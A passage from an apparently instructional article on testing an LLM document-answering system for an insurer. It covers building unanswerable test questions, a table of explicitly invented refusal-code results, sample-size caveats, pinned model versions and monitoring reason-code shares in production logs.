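Removing a page creates good test cases for missing information but not for other problems. To create a conflict between pages, the tester can add an outdated page with a different limit and leave off its date. To create a question that needs customer input, the tester can remove the sentence that identifies which home the customer means.

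The fourth step matters because small differences in setup can change the result. The team in the forum thread got invented values in the playground but not through the API. Anthropic also adds instructions to the prompt when a developer turns on structured output, so a free-text test would give the model a different prompt.

Results for each reason can reveal problems that the total hides. These are invented results for 300 unanswerable questions:

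| Expected code | Questions | Right code | Wrong code | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing_information | 120 | 104 | 10 | 6 |
| customer_input_needed | 80 | 44 | 28 | 8 |
| staff_decision_needed | 60 | 33 | 9 | 18 |
| not_permitted | 40 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 300 | 219 | 48 | 33 |

The overall missed-refusal rate is 11%, but it is 30% for questions that need an employee's decision. The model may be picking one of two conflicting pages, and a prompt that tells it to compare them might help. The model usually refuses questions that need customer input, but it often gives the wrong code, so the application searches again when it should ask the customer. Clearer definitions of the codes might fix this without changing how often the model refuses.

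The smaller groups give less precise results. With 60 questions, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points. A very important reason needs more test questions than it would get in proportion to its share of real traffic.

For a form with many fields, the developer should also count results for each field separately, because a model could invent every missing due date and still have a low overall error rate.

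The company should use the costs in the break-even rule to decide what error rates it will accept before it sees the results. It should rerun the same questions whenever the model, prompt, schema or document search changes. If a provider offers dated model versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, using one reduces the chance that the model changes without the developer noticing.

Between tests, the application's own checks can reveal new problems. Vonage counts the cases where the model labels a value as fitting the pattern but the program finds that it doesn't. There were none in its test, so an increase would suggest that the model's behavior has changed. The insurance company could track the share of quotations that aren't on the named page and the share of each reason code. If "missing_information" rises from 10% to 25% of replies in a week, the cause could be a new model, a broken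 search or a new policy whose pages nobody has added, and the company should be able to tell which from the log.
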